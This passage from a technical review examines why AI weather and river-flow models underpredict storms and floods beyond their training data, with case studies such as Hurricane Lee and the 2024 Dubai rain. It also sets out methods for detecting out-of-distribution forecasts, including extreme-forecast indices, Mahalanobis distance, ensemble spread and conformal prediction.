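The experiment used ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, but the researchers measured strength by sea-level air pressure, which falls as a cyclone strengthens. They removed every global snapshot in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm in ERA5. This removed a quarter of the data. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

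| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the snapshots, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with the full record |
| No strong cyclones | All snapshots with a Category 3–5 storm | Storms barely pass 980 hPa |
| None in the Western Pacific | Snapshots with such storms in that basin | All storms tested there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |
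| None in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with such storms in that basin | All storms tested there intensify, many to well below 970 hPa |

The random removal rules out a shortage of data as the explanation. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset and ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states, producing 255 forecasts per storm for each dataset. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the full-record networks reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, then strengthening slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for five days. Lee's actual winds rose by 140 km/h in 24 hours.

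Forecasts that began before a storm became strong had some skill for about a day. As the real storm approached 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped intensifying. It deepened through about 8 of the 18 hPa between the strongest tropical storm in the training data and the Category 5 threshold. When the forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the network weakened it towards intensities found in that data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

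The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones had still seen many storms with pressures below 988 hPa. These were extratropical cyclones, the large storms of the middle latitudes, which draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air. Tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, and their winds strengthen much more for the same drop in pressure. Training on low pressures in extratropical cyclones therefore did not help the networks forecast strong tropical ones.

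Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help the networks forecast storms in the Western Pacific. Networks trained without Western Pacific examples performed about as well as the full-record networks on 3 of 13 storms there, and worse on the rest. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from. This transfer between oceans, called translocation, surprised them because a network can infer location from its inputs and could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

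They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds around a tropical cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity and f is the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward force on the circling air. The storms in ERA5 satisfied the equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, forecasts from the networks trained on the full record and from those trained without strong cyclones violated it to a similar degree. Checking forecasts against this equation would therefore have flagged the good ones as well as the bad ones.

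The experiment tested only FourCastNet, an older deterministic model, and required it to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5. The model might be able to forecast a storm only slightly stronger than those in its training data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in a similar way, but they did not test any. Partly in response to this work, Chalumeau and colleagues evaluated newer ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found improvements in several respects. However, those ensembles had strong cyclones in their training data, so these results do not show that they can extrapolate.

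### Dubai's rain and the storms that resembled it

The storm that hit the United Arab Emirates on 16 April 2024 gave researchers a natural example of an event new to one region. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth of rain, and that the national maximum was 259.5 mm in 24 hours.

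In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models forecast the Dubai storm. They averaged rainfall over a box 100 km wide around the city and used ERA5 as the truth. By that measure, the storm peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training data.

| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rain around Dubai |
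|---|---|
| ERA5, used as the truth | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | More than 50 mm |
| AIFS, ECMWF's single-forecast AI model, 5 days ahead | More than 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | More than 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well. The AI models forecast far more rain than their training data contained for Dubai. Neither the northward wind nor the humidity was unprecedented there on its own, but the two had never been so high together, so the amount of moisture moving north was new for Dubai. However, the training data contained many extratropical cyclones across the Northern Hemisphere's middle latitudes with as much moisture transport and rain.

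Retraining GraphCast without those cyclones would have cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned it, continuing to train the finished model on altered data. They capped the rain in similar cyclones outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for April 2024 then fell to slightly above 30 mm. The cap should have made little difference if the model had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai. The fine-tuned model still predicted the right winds and pressure pattern, and its average accuracy worldwide hardly changed.

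This is good evidence that distant storms shaped the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated without them. Capping a storm's rain, unlike deleting the storm, creates a false example in which a powerful, moist cyclone produces no more than 30 mm. A network that learned this false rule would forecast too little rain for Dubai even if it could otherwise extrapolate. Settling the question would require retraining the model without the similar storms.

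Sun and colleagues also traced which parts of the global input affected GraphCast's and AIFS's rain forecasts for Dubai six hours later. Both models responded to conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, much farther away than weather can travel in six hours. Sun and colleagues treat this as a possible way for the models to learn across regions, not as proof that they do.

Models could still forecast poorly when their training data included a precedent. The researchers selected the five wettest extratropical cyclones of 2020 to 2023, which produced about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included a similar storm with 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. Part of the reason is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Heavy rain is concentrated in small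 areas, so a smoothed forecast loses the peak. FuXi's one-day forecast for the Dubai storm exceeded the local training maximum, but its smoother five-day forecast did not, even though the storm was equally new to the model at both lead times.

AI forecasts of the July 2021 Henan flood were also better on pattern than on amount. Messori and colleagues review work by Li and Zhao, who compared GraphCast and FuXi with HRES. Both AI models captured the large-scale conditions, including Typhoon In-Fa and the flow of moisture. In forecasts made a few days ahead, GraphCast predicted the timing and location of the rain better than HRES. But it predicted too little total rain, even when the forecast began at the start of the event, and HRES predicted the total better. Without a retrained version for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from a lack of similar storms in the training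 data and how much from smoothing.

### Generating an extreme storm is easier than forecasting one

Tsao and colleagues got a more encouraging result with StormGen, their machine-learning storm generator for southeast Texas. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm's rainfall and the characteristics the user wants, such as duration and peak intensity, and generates many possible versions of the remaining hours on a 3 km grid.

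Before training, the researchers set a boundary to separate out the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall. They removed all 96 storm windows beyond it from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. A window is a stretch of rainfall data, so these may not be 96 separate storms. The researchers then generated 32 continuations, or members, for each withheld window.

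For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of the members fell within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. If a storm lasted 40 hours and peaked at 80 mm an hour, for example, a match would last 32 to 50 hours and peak at 64 to 100 mm an hour. The share of matches did not fall systematically for more severe storms. This suggests that StormGen can extrapolate to some degree, but storms were withheld based on their combination of duration and peak, so some may have had a duration or a peak that appeared in its training data in other storms.

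For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain near the time of landfall and generated 64 continuations of 32 to 96 hours. In two catchments north of central Houston, the median generated rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 mm, about 60% more than the 168 mm in the reference data. The reference data come from a weather model that uses radar and other observations, and they may differ from rain gauge records.

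StormGen did not have to work out that any of these storms would become extreme. The researchers requested an extreme type of storm, defined from the training data, without giving the duration or peak of the storm being tested. A forecast has to estimate whether the storm will become extreme in the first place. If h is the rain so far, E means that the storm becomes extreme and F means that rainfall exceeds a catchment's flood threshold, the probability a manager needs is

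P(F | h) = P(F | h, E) P(E | h) + P(F | h, not E) P(not E | h)

StormGen's test concerns only the first factor, P(F | h, E). Suppose that half of the generated extreme storms would flood the catchment, that 2% of storms with this beginning become extreme, and that the rest never cause a flood. The probability of a flood is then 1%. A manager who treated the 50% as a forecast would overestimate the risk by a factor of 50.

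The test also began only with storms known to have become extreme, so it could not reveal false alarms. FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would intensify, so StormGen's success does not contradict FourCastNet's failure. Tsao and colleagues propose using the generated storms to test flood defences, which requires storms that are plausible but not necessarily imminent.

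Estimating how often such storms occur is a separate problem. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of estimate on heatwaves in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They trained an AI emulator, a fast imitation of a physical model, on 100 years of output from a simplified climate model called PlaSim. PlaSim takes little computing power, so they could compare the emulator with 50,000 PlaSim simulations of the same season. The emulator gave the wrong return periods for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, even for events expected every decade or so. Its estimate for a 2,000-year heatwave in France was correct only because its return-period curve happened to cross PlaSim's there.

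The same emulator was useful for a narrower task, forecasting which PlaSim simulations were heading towards extreme heat. The researchers duplicated those simulations and stopped less promising ones. With only 400 simulations at a time, this method gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years. The emulator only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim's equations produced the extreme temperatures. The return periods describe PlaSim's climate, which may differ from the real one.

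### The ceiling in river-flow networks

Even a perfect rainfall forecast has to pass through a river model before it becomes a flood warning. Many AI river models, including ECMWF's AIFL, are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) note that these have outperformed traditional hydrological models at various tasks. An LSTM processes the weather one day at a time and carries information forward in numbers called cell states, which can come to represent such things as snow or wet soil. For one cell, the calculation is

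c(t) = f(t) c(t − 1) + i(t) g(t)

h(t) = o(t) tanh[c(t)]

Here c is the cell state and g is the new information from the day's weather, which the network squeezes into the range −1 to 1. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. They control how much of the old state the cell keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. The function tanh also returns values between −1 and 1. In the standard design, the predicted flow q is a weighted sum over all the cells:

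q(t) = b + Σ wₖhₖ(t)

Since each hₖ must lie between −1 and 1, the flow can never exceed

q_max = b + Σ |wₖ|

Training fixes b and the weights wₖ. After that, no amount of rain can raise the forecast above q_max.

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, calculated that an LSTM trained on 196 catchments in Switzerland could not predict flows above 73 mm a day, expressed as a depth of water over the whole catchment. The training data contained flows of up to 183 mm a day, so the network could not reproduce the largest floods it was trained on. A likely reason is that very large floods are too rare to contribute much to the average error that training reduces.

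The researchers also gave the network artificial storms of increasing intensity. As the storms grew, a smaller share of the rain reached the river. Hydrologists usually expect the opposite, because wet ground can absorb less of each additional millimetre. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark of physical tests for river models, found an even weaker response in another LSTM, which turned only 35 of 526 mm of added rain into runoff.

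The output limit only partly explains this behaviour. In one-day storms, the cell states stayed short of their full range because, according to Baste and colleagues, the gates kept information about the extreme rain out of the cells. The product i(t)g(t) is always less than 1, so a single day of rain adds less than 1 to a cell state, and a cell that starts at zero can reach a tanh value of no more than 0.76. Once i and g are close to their limits, 200 mm and 400 mm of rain have almost the same effect. Larger networks and more varied training data reduced the problem but did not reliably solve it.

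A hybrid model avoids the ceiling by letting a neural network set the parameters of a simple physical model, which then calculates the flow. The physical part keeps account of the water stored in the catchment:

S(t + 1) = S(t) + P(t) − E(t) − Q(t)

S is the stored water, P is rain, E is evaporation and Q is river flow. In the simplest version, Q = kS, where k is the fraction that drains each day. If k is 0.3, an extra 100 mm in storage adds 30 mm to the day's flow, and an extra 400 mm adds 120 mm. The hybrid model that Baste and colleagues used for comparison did not show the LSTM's shrinking response to heavier storms.

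In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and an LSTM on real data from years without large floods, then tested them on years with rarer, larger ones. The two models performed similarly in most cases, but for the most extreme floods the hybrid had slightly smaller errors and could produce higher peaks. The small difference suggests that the ceiling affects relatively few floods, although those are the ones most likely to require an evacuation.

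Fully physics-based river models also have no built-in ceiling, but their forecasts of extreme events can still be too high or too low. Their parameters, like k in the hybrids, may be wrong once a river leaves its banks or a dam begins to spill.

ECMWF tested AIFL on about 2,000 river basins from 2021 to 2024. Taccari and colleagues report no false alarms for floods with return periods of up to 50 years, but the model missed some floods, particularly the rarest. It signalled a roughly 20-year flood in Belgium, during Storm Henk in January 2024, up to six days before the peak. Across all conditions, its forecasts had almost no overall bias in water volume.

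An official who receives an AIFL alert therefore has strong grounds to act, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that no extreme flood is coming. The LSTM ceiling could have caused the misses, but so could rainfall forecasts that were too low or training that favours average outcomes, and ECMWF does not attribute the misses to the ceiling.

### Why a plausible forecast is no reassurance

An alarm based on local records would have cast doubt on GraphCast's good forecast for Dubai. Comparing a single variable with the global record can lead to the opposite mistake, trusting a bad forecast. The training data for the FourCastNet networks that excluded strong tropical cyclones still included pressures as low as those of a Category 5 storm, because some mid-latitude storms had them. A useful comparison has to use several variables together to check whether the training data contain storms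 of the same type and similar strength.

The forecasts themselves gave little sign that they were wrong. Those networks predicted everyday global weather as well as the others did, and their tracks for the Category 5 storms were comparable. All 255 of their forecasts for Hurricane Lee wrongly kept its central pressure above 980 hPa, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy. An emergency manager would have seen an ordinary-looking Category 3 storm. A river network near the highest flow it can predict can likewise produce a smooth flood curve with a believable peak that is much too low.

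An alarm that sounds when a forecast leaves the range of the training data would also have failed, because the networks' predicted storms stayed close to that range. Checking the starting conditions would have worked better once a storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data. But in forecasts that began a day before the storm crossed 988 hPa, its starting strength was still within the training range, and the network never predicted the out-of-range strength that followed.

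## How can a tool detect that it is outside its data?

Nobody can measure a forecast's error before the event, so a tool has to rely on indirect signs, such as a forecast far above past values, inputs unlike the training data, different results from separately trained models, or rain gauge readings that already differ from the forecast. Each sign is missing in some dangerous cases. Events outside the data are also so rare that most alarms from even an accurate detector would be false.

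### Comparing the forecast with past weather

The simplest check estimates the probability of a new record from the share of ensemble members that exceed the old one. This works only if the model's rainfall amounts are comparable with the gauge's, and often they are not. A global model averages rain over wide grid cells, so its forecast can stay below a gauge's record even when it correctly predicts an exceptional storm.

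ECMWF avoids this mismatch by comparing each forecast with the current model's forecasts for past dates. These "re-forecasts" form a model climate. According to ECMWF's *Creation of M-Climate*, it contains 1,980 values for each place, time of year and lead time, from nine runs for each of 20 years, with 11 ensemble members per run. If the model always produces too little rain over a mountain range, both the forecast and the model climate are too low, so comparing them removes much of the bias.

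The Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) summarises the comparison in one number. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) gives the formula as

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp

Here p is a quantile level of the model climate, and F(p) is the share of ensemble members below that quantile. If the forecast has the same distribution as the model climate, F(p) equals p and the index is 0. If every member is above the model climate's maximum, F(p) is 0 for every p and the index is 1. The lowest possible value is −1.

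The integral equals an average over the members, in which a member at quantile c contributes (2/π) arcsin(2c − 1). A member at the median contributes 0, one at the 90th percentile 0.59, one at the 99th percentile 0.87, and one at or above the maximum 1. If 60% of members are at the maximum and the rest are at the median, the EFI is 0.6. *Recent developments in extreme weather forecasting* (Zsótér, 2006) explains that the original version of the index gave only 0.19 for the same forecast. ECMWF added the square root to make the index more sensitive to the tails. According to ECMWF's *Extreme forecast index*, values from 0.5 to 0.8 generally mean unusual weather is likely, and higher values usually mean very unusual or extreme weather.

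A member that exceeds the model climate's maximum by 1 mm contributes as much to the EFI as one that exceeds it by 200 mm. ECMWF therefore publishes a second index, the Shift of Tails (SOT). For high values it is

SOT = [Q_f(90) − Q_c(99)] / [Q_c(99) − Q_c(90)]

where Q_f(90) is the 90th percentile of the forecast, and Q_c(90) and Q_c(99) are percentiles of the model climate. Suppose that the model climate's 90th percentile is 30 mm of rain and its 99th is 60 mm. A forecast with a 90th percentile of 75 mm has an SOT of 0.5, and one with 150 mm has an SOT of 3. A positive value means that at least a tenth of the members exceed the model climate's 99th percentile. ECMWF suggests that users focus on values above 0.5.

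Both indices measure how unusual a forecast is. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), which calculated the EFI for an AI weather model against that model's own climate, stresses that the index does not measure accuracy. A very unusual forecast can be accurate, as happened before the floods that killed more than 200 people in Germany and Belgium in July 2021. According to *Extreme rain in Germany and Belgium in July 2021*, by Magnusson, Simmons and colleagues, ERA5 has 104 mm in 48 hours over the worst-hit region, almost twice the previous maximum since 1950. The EFI highlighted western Germany three days ahead. In the last ensemble before the event, the median was about as high as the wettest of 1,200 re-forecasts. The last high-resolution forecast gave 107 mm, and weather stations measured an average of 120 mm.

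The rain was therefore far outside the local record, but the forecast was good. An alarm that marked every very unusual forecast as unreliable would have wrongly discredited this one, as it would have for Dubai in 2024. In Germany and Belgium, the less reliable step came after the rainfall forecast. ECMWF's land model sent only 20–25% of the rain straight into runoff in its shortest-range forecasts, which Magnusson and colleagues think was probably too little. An index calculated from rain alone cannot detect that problem.

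The EFI also depends on what the model can produce. According to forecaster training slides from EUMeTrain, the EFI is unlikely to capture the full threat from intense, very localised storms and does not directly account for ground that is already saturated. A forecast can also fall outside the model climate without breaking a record, because 20 years of re-forecasts may contain nothing as extreme as the worst day in 70 years of observations. The limits of the model climate change with the size of the sample. When Zsótér combined re-forecasts from 31 days of each year instead of one, the highest January temperature for Reading in England rose by 3 °C and the lowest fell by 4 °C.

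An AI model's re-forecasts of the past 20 years mostly cover dates in its training data, so they may be more accurate than its forecasts of new weather. The model climate built from them would then be a slightly misleading baseline.

### Distance from the training data

A more direct test measures how far the current situation is from the cases the model learned from. It can use several variables together, so it can detect an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values. The Mahalanobis distance does this by allowing for the way variables usually move together:

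D = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here x is the list of current values, m is the list of their averages in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair is related. For two variables in standard units with correlation r, the formula reduces to

D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Let x be the humidity over a city and y the strength of the wind from the sea, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose their correlation is 0.8, a figure invented for this example. At (2, 2), both are two standard deviations above average. The squared Mahalanobis distance is D² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 4.4, so the distance is 2.1. At (2, −2), the air is just as humid but the sea wind is unusually weak. The middle term becomes positive, so D² is 40 and the distance is 6.3.

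| Humidity, wind | Ordinary straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Cases at least this far out, if both follow bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1 in 9 |
| (4, 4) | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1 in 7,300 |
| (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 | 1 in 485 million |

At (2, −2), both variables are within their usual ranges, so checking each one separately would not reveal a problem. At (4, 4), both would probably break records, but the combination is less unusual than (2, −2) because the two variables usually rise and fall together.

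The calculation treats the training data as a single oval cloud, which describes weather poorly. Rainfall is zero on most days and occasionally very heavy, and summer and winter form separate clusters. The covariance matrix also becomes hard to estimate as variables are added. With a thousand variables, the matrix has 500,500 separate entries, while the 44 years from 1979 to 2022 contain about 16,000 days, many of them similar to the day before. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the method is good at finding inputs very different from the training data but frequently misses those only slightly different.

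Looking for the nearest past case doesn't require assuming that the data form an oval cloud, but it works poorly with many variables. It would take about 10³⁰ years of weather maps to find two that matched over the whole Northern Hemisphere to within observational error, so every day is unprecedented if the comparison is detailed enough. Developers have to limit the comparison to a small region or a few variables, and that choice can determine whether an event counts as unprecedented, as it would have for the Henan storm.

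ClimaMeter, a service that studies how climate change has affected recent extreme events, uses this approach. It measures the average distance between the event's weather map and the closest maps from two past periods. If that distance is below the 75th percentile for ordinary days in both periods, it reports that similar events have occurred before. If the pattern is exceptional and has no good matches, ClimaMeter rates its analysis "no confidence". An out-of-record warning must likewise rate the analysis rather than the weather.

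Mapmakers have gone further and tested whether distance predicts error. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a method for models that map things like soil or vegetation from scattered field samples. They put all input variables in standard units and multiply each by its importance in the model, so that a variable the model barely uses cannot trigger an alarm. The dissimilarity index for a new location k is then

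DI = d_k / d̄

where d_k is the distance to the nearest training point and d̄ is the average distance between training points. The "area of applicability" contains the locations where this index is below a threshold. Inside it, the error measured during testing should apply on average.

Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the index across the training points, calculating each point's index with only points from other test groups as possible neighbours. With this threshold, the average error inside the area almost equalled the error measured in testing across 972 simulated mapping tasks. In one example, the root mean square error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside, on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *waywiser* (2023), the later published version of the method instead sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

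These results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The simulated quantity was a clear function of the inputs, so most of the error came from gaps in the data. Weather is also partly random, which weakens the link between distance and error. Meyer and Pebesma emphasise that predictions can still be accurate at distant locations. The index also ignores how many training points are nearby, so one isolated point produces the same value as a hundred. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting the training points within the threshold distance.

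Developers of a weather or flood tool should keep whole storms or years together when they group its test data. Successive hours of one storm are nearly identical, so if an hour's nearest neighbour can be the hour before, typical distances will look tiny and the threshold will be far too strict. But keeping data for testing can weaken the model. *Accelerating HEC-RAS* (2025) describes a fast neural-network version of a standard river simulator, tested on the Mississippi flood of 2011. A version trained on only part of the data from 2002 and 2008, with the rest kept for validation, severely underpredicted the flood peak. A version trained on all of those data did better.

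A tool can also measure how far a new input is from the training data using the features a neural network calculates on the way to its output. These are far fewer than the raw inputs and represent what the network has learned to distinguish. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) cites earlier work in which the distance to the nearest training examples, measured this way, performed as well as the best detectors of the time. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that features often violate the assumptions behind the Mahalanobis distance, partly because the lengths of the feature vectors vary widely. It also found that dividing each vector by its length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection.

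That evidence comes from networks that classify photographs, and it may not carry over to weather. A network's features can also omit an important difference. If training never required it to distinguish a Category 5 hurricane from a deep winter storm, the two may be close together in its feature space. No distance method can detect a change in something the tool does not measure, such as a collapsed levee.

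### Disagreement among models

Several networks that fit the same data well should give similar answers where examples are plentiful. Where there are none, nothing in the training forces them to agree. Their disagreement can therefore serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Developers can train one design several times from different random starting weights, which they call a deep ensemble. Alternatively, they can train a Bayesian network, in which each weight has a range of possible values instead of one. Its forecast averages over them:

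p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here y is the outcome, x is the input, D is the training data and w is the full set of weights. The term p(w | D) measures how plausible each set of weights is, given the data.

Most AI weather ensembles represent only the uncertainty that comes from chance in the weather, according to *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas et al., 2026). WeatherNext 2 is an exception because it combines separately trained networks. Kieckhefen and colleagues built BEAST, which they describe as the first Bayesian global weather model with a 0.25-degree (about 28 km) grid. During training, they drew 96 samples of the weights at a time on 384 supercomputer nodes. Even at that scale, they had to assume that every weight varies independently and follows a bell curve, so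 the model's stated uncertainty is an approximation.

If an ensemble contains several models with several members each, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(y) = E_θ[Var(y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | θ])

Here θ stands for the choice of model. The first part is the average variance within a model, and the second is the variance between the models' averages. Suppose one network forecasts 80 and 120 mm of rain from two slightly different starting states, and another forecasts 180 and 220 mm. The variance within each network is 400, the variance between their averages (100 and 200 mm) is 2,500, and the total is 2,900. About 86% of the uncertainty comes from the choice of network, which suggests that the training data do not determine how much rain such a storm should bring.

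*Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applied this split to tropical cyclones. Its system, Pangu-Bayes, combines eight samples of the network's weights with six variations of the atmospheric state. Varying the state gave a smaller track error than varying the weights in at least one forecast for 69 of 88 cyclones. Varying the weights gave a smaller intensity error in at least one forecast for 58 cyclones. These are weak criteria, since a storm with many forecasts has many chances to meet them.

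The more important result for detection is that greater spread was not necessarily more useful. In a subset of forecasts chosen because they showed both patterns, varying the weights usually produced more spread in storm position, but varying the state produced more accurate tracks. In the case studies of typhoons Mawar and Khanun, both kinds of variation missed parts of the strongest early intensification, so the ensemble was overconfident about the behaviour most likely to surprise people in a coastal city.

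Splitting the variance can still expose a problem that the total hides. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, worked with Aardvark, an AI model that makes forecasts directly from raw observations. They added random noise in the part of the model that processes observations, and randomly switched off parts of the network that steps the weather forward. When they withheld data from IASI, the satellite instrument with the most influence on the forecast, the observation part of the variance rose by 66–84% in forecasts one to four days ahead, while the total changed by no more than 4%.

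Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors. Let each model's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The expected variance among their forecasts is then

σ²(1 − ρ)

If the models' errors are typically 50 mm of rain and have a correlation of 0.9, their forecasts will typically differ from their shared average by only about 16 mm. At a correlation of 1, the models agree perfectly and all have the same error. Something close to this happened when researchers retrained FourCastNet five times without strong tropical cyclones, and every forecast for Hurricane Lee was too weak.

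Meyer and Pebesma found a similar failure in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Outside the training range, the averaged predictions became highly unreliable, but the individual trees' predictions did not vary more. In their mapping example, the geographical pattern of this variation did not match the true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true errors.

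Using models with different designs and data should reduce the error they share. A physics-based model is particularly valuable in a group of AI models because its equations do not come from the training record, though a shared starting analysis can still cause errors in all of them. Thresholds do not transfer easily between such systems. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) notes that Bayesian models and deep ensembles often use different measures of uncertainty, which makes them hard to compare.

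### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with a stated chance of containing the outcome. In the basic version, a developer takes past forecasts for cases not used in training and sorts their errors by size. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the interval extends above and below the new forecast by the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely. With 99 past cases, the new error is equally likely to have any of 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

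An unprecedented event, such as a cyclone stronger than any in the data or a flood after a levee collapse, breaks the exchangeability assumption. It doesn't come from the same collection of cases, so past errors put no limit on the new one. Even under exchangeability, the guarantee is an average over all days. If 5% of days are extreme, the intervals could miss on every one of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by succeeding on about 95% of the others.

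Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested an online version that adjusts as new observations arrive. It does not assume exchangeability. It takes an ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and adds padding c to both ends. After each outcome, it updates the padding:

c_new = c_old + η(err − α)

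Here err is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate of 0.1, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If η is 2 mm, a miss moves each end of the interval outward by 1.8 mm, and a success moves each end inward by 0.2 mm. One miss therefore balances nine successes, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

Asch and colleagues applied a variant of this rule to temperature and rain forecasts from GenCast, NeuralGCM (which combines physical equations with neural networks) and ECMWF's AI ensemble. The original intervals were usually too narrow. With the correction, coverage typically came within one percentage point of the target in days or weeks, and average coverage for 2022 to 2024 matched the target almost exactly.

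Coverage was worse on extreme days, when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction partly fixed coverage of extreme temperatures but only marginally improved coverage of extreme rain. Asch and colleagues state that the theoretical guarantee does not apply to extremes considered separately. They also note that adding ensemble members cannot solve the problem, because a larger ensemble reproduces the model's errors more precisely.

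Part of the drop comes from the forecaster's dilemma, since the researchers selected the extreme days by their outcome. A forecast that always gives the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of past weather is perfectly calibrated in a stable climate, but its coverage on days above the 95th percentile is zero. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the original intervals were too narrow in general than that AI models have a special defect in extremes. Either way, an emergency manager has the same practical problem, because an interval labelled 90% contains the outcome less often on the days that matter most.

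The online method also reacts too slowly to protect against a single storm. A five-day forecast cannot affect the padding until five days later, when the flood may be over. In the simple version above, a miss by 200 mm widens the next interval no more than a miss by 1 mm. The method is better suited to detecting lasting changes. If the padding at many locations rises for weeks after an update to the input analyses, the model is probably receiving data unlike its training data.

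### Most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1 forecast in 10,000 is outside a tool's data, and that a detector catches 95% of these cases but gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million forecasts, it would catch 95 of the 100 that are outside the data and give false alarms on 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, about 1 in 106, would be correct.

For a city that receives four forecasts a day, this means about 15 false alarms a year and one real case roughly every seven years. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary cases, like the one for the area of applicability, would flag 5% of ordinary forecasts, and only about 1 alarm in 527 would be correct.

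Requiring two detectors to agree can help a great deal, but only if they make different mistakes. The table assumes that each detector is as accurate as before and that the two catch real cases independently. The last row shows the effect of using one detector only when severe weather is already forecast. It assumes that 1% of forecasts are for severe weather and that these forecasts include 80 of the 100 real cases.

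| Rule, applied to a million forecasts | Real cases caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95 | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| Two detectors with unrelated false alarms | 90 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two detectors, where the second repeats a fifth of the first's false alarms | 90 | 2,000 | 1 in 23 |
| One detector, used only in forecast severe weather | 76 | 99 | About 2 in 5 |

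Two distance measures calculated from the same inputs would probably share many false alarms, while a distance measure and a set of rain gauges should share fewer. Running the detector only when severe weather is forecast is simple and effective, but it misses every unusual event that follows an ordinary forecast.

Staged alerts make a high false-alarm rate more tolerable by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal could automatically start extra model runs, which use few resources. If those runs disagree or a second signal appears, a forecaster could examine the case, and only a confirmed problem would reach the emergency manager. Weather services already use stages for extreme forecasts. UCAR, a US consortium that trains forecasters, describes an automated UK Met Office product that marks areas with an Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) above 0.5 as unusual and those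 above 0.8 as extreme.

### When the forecast stays ordinary

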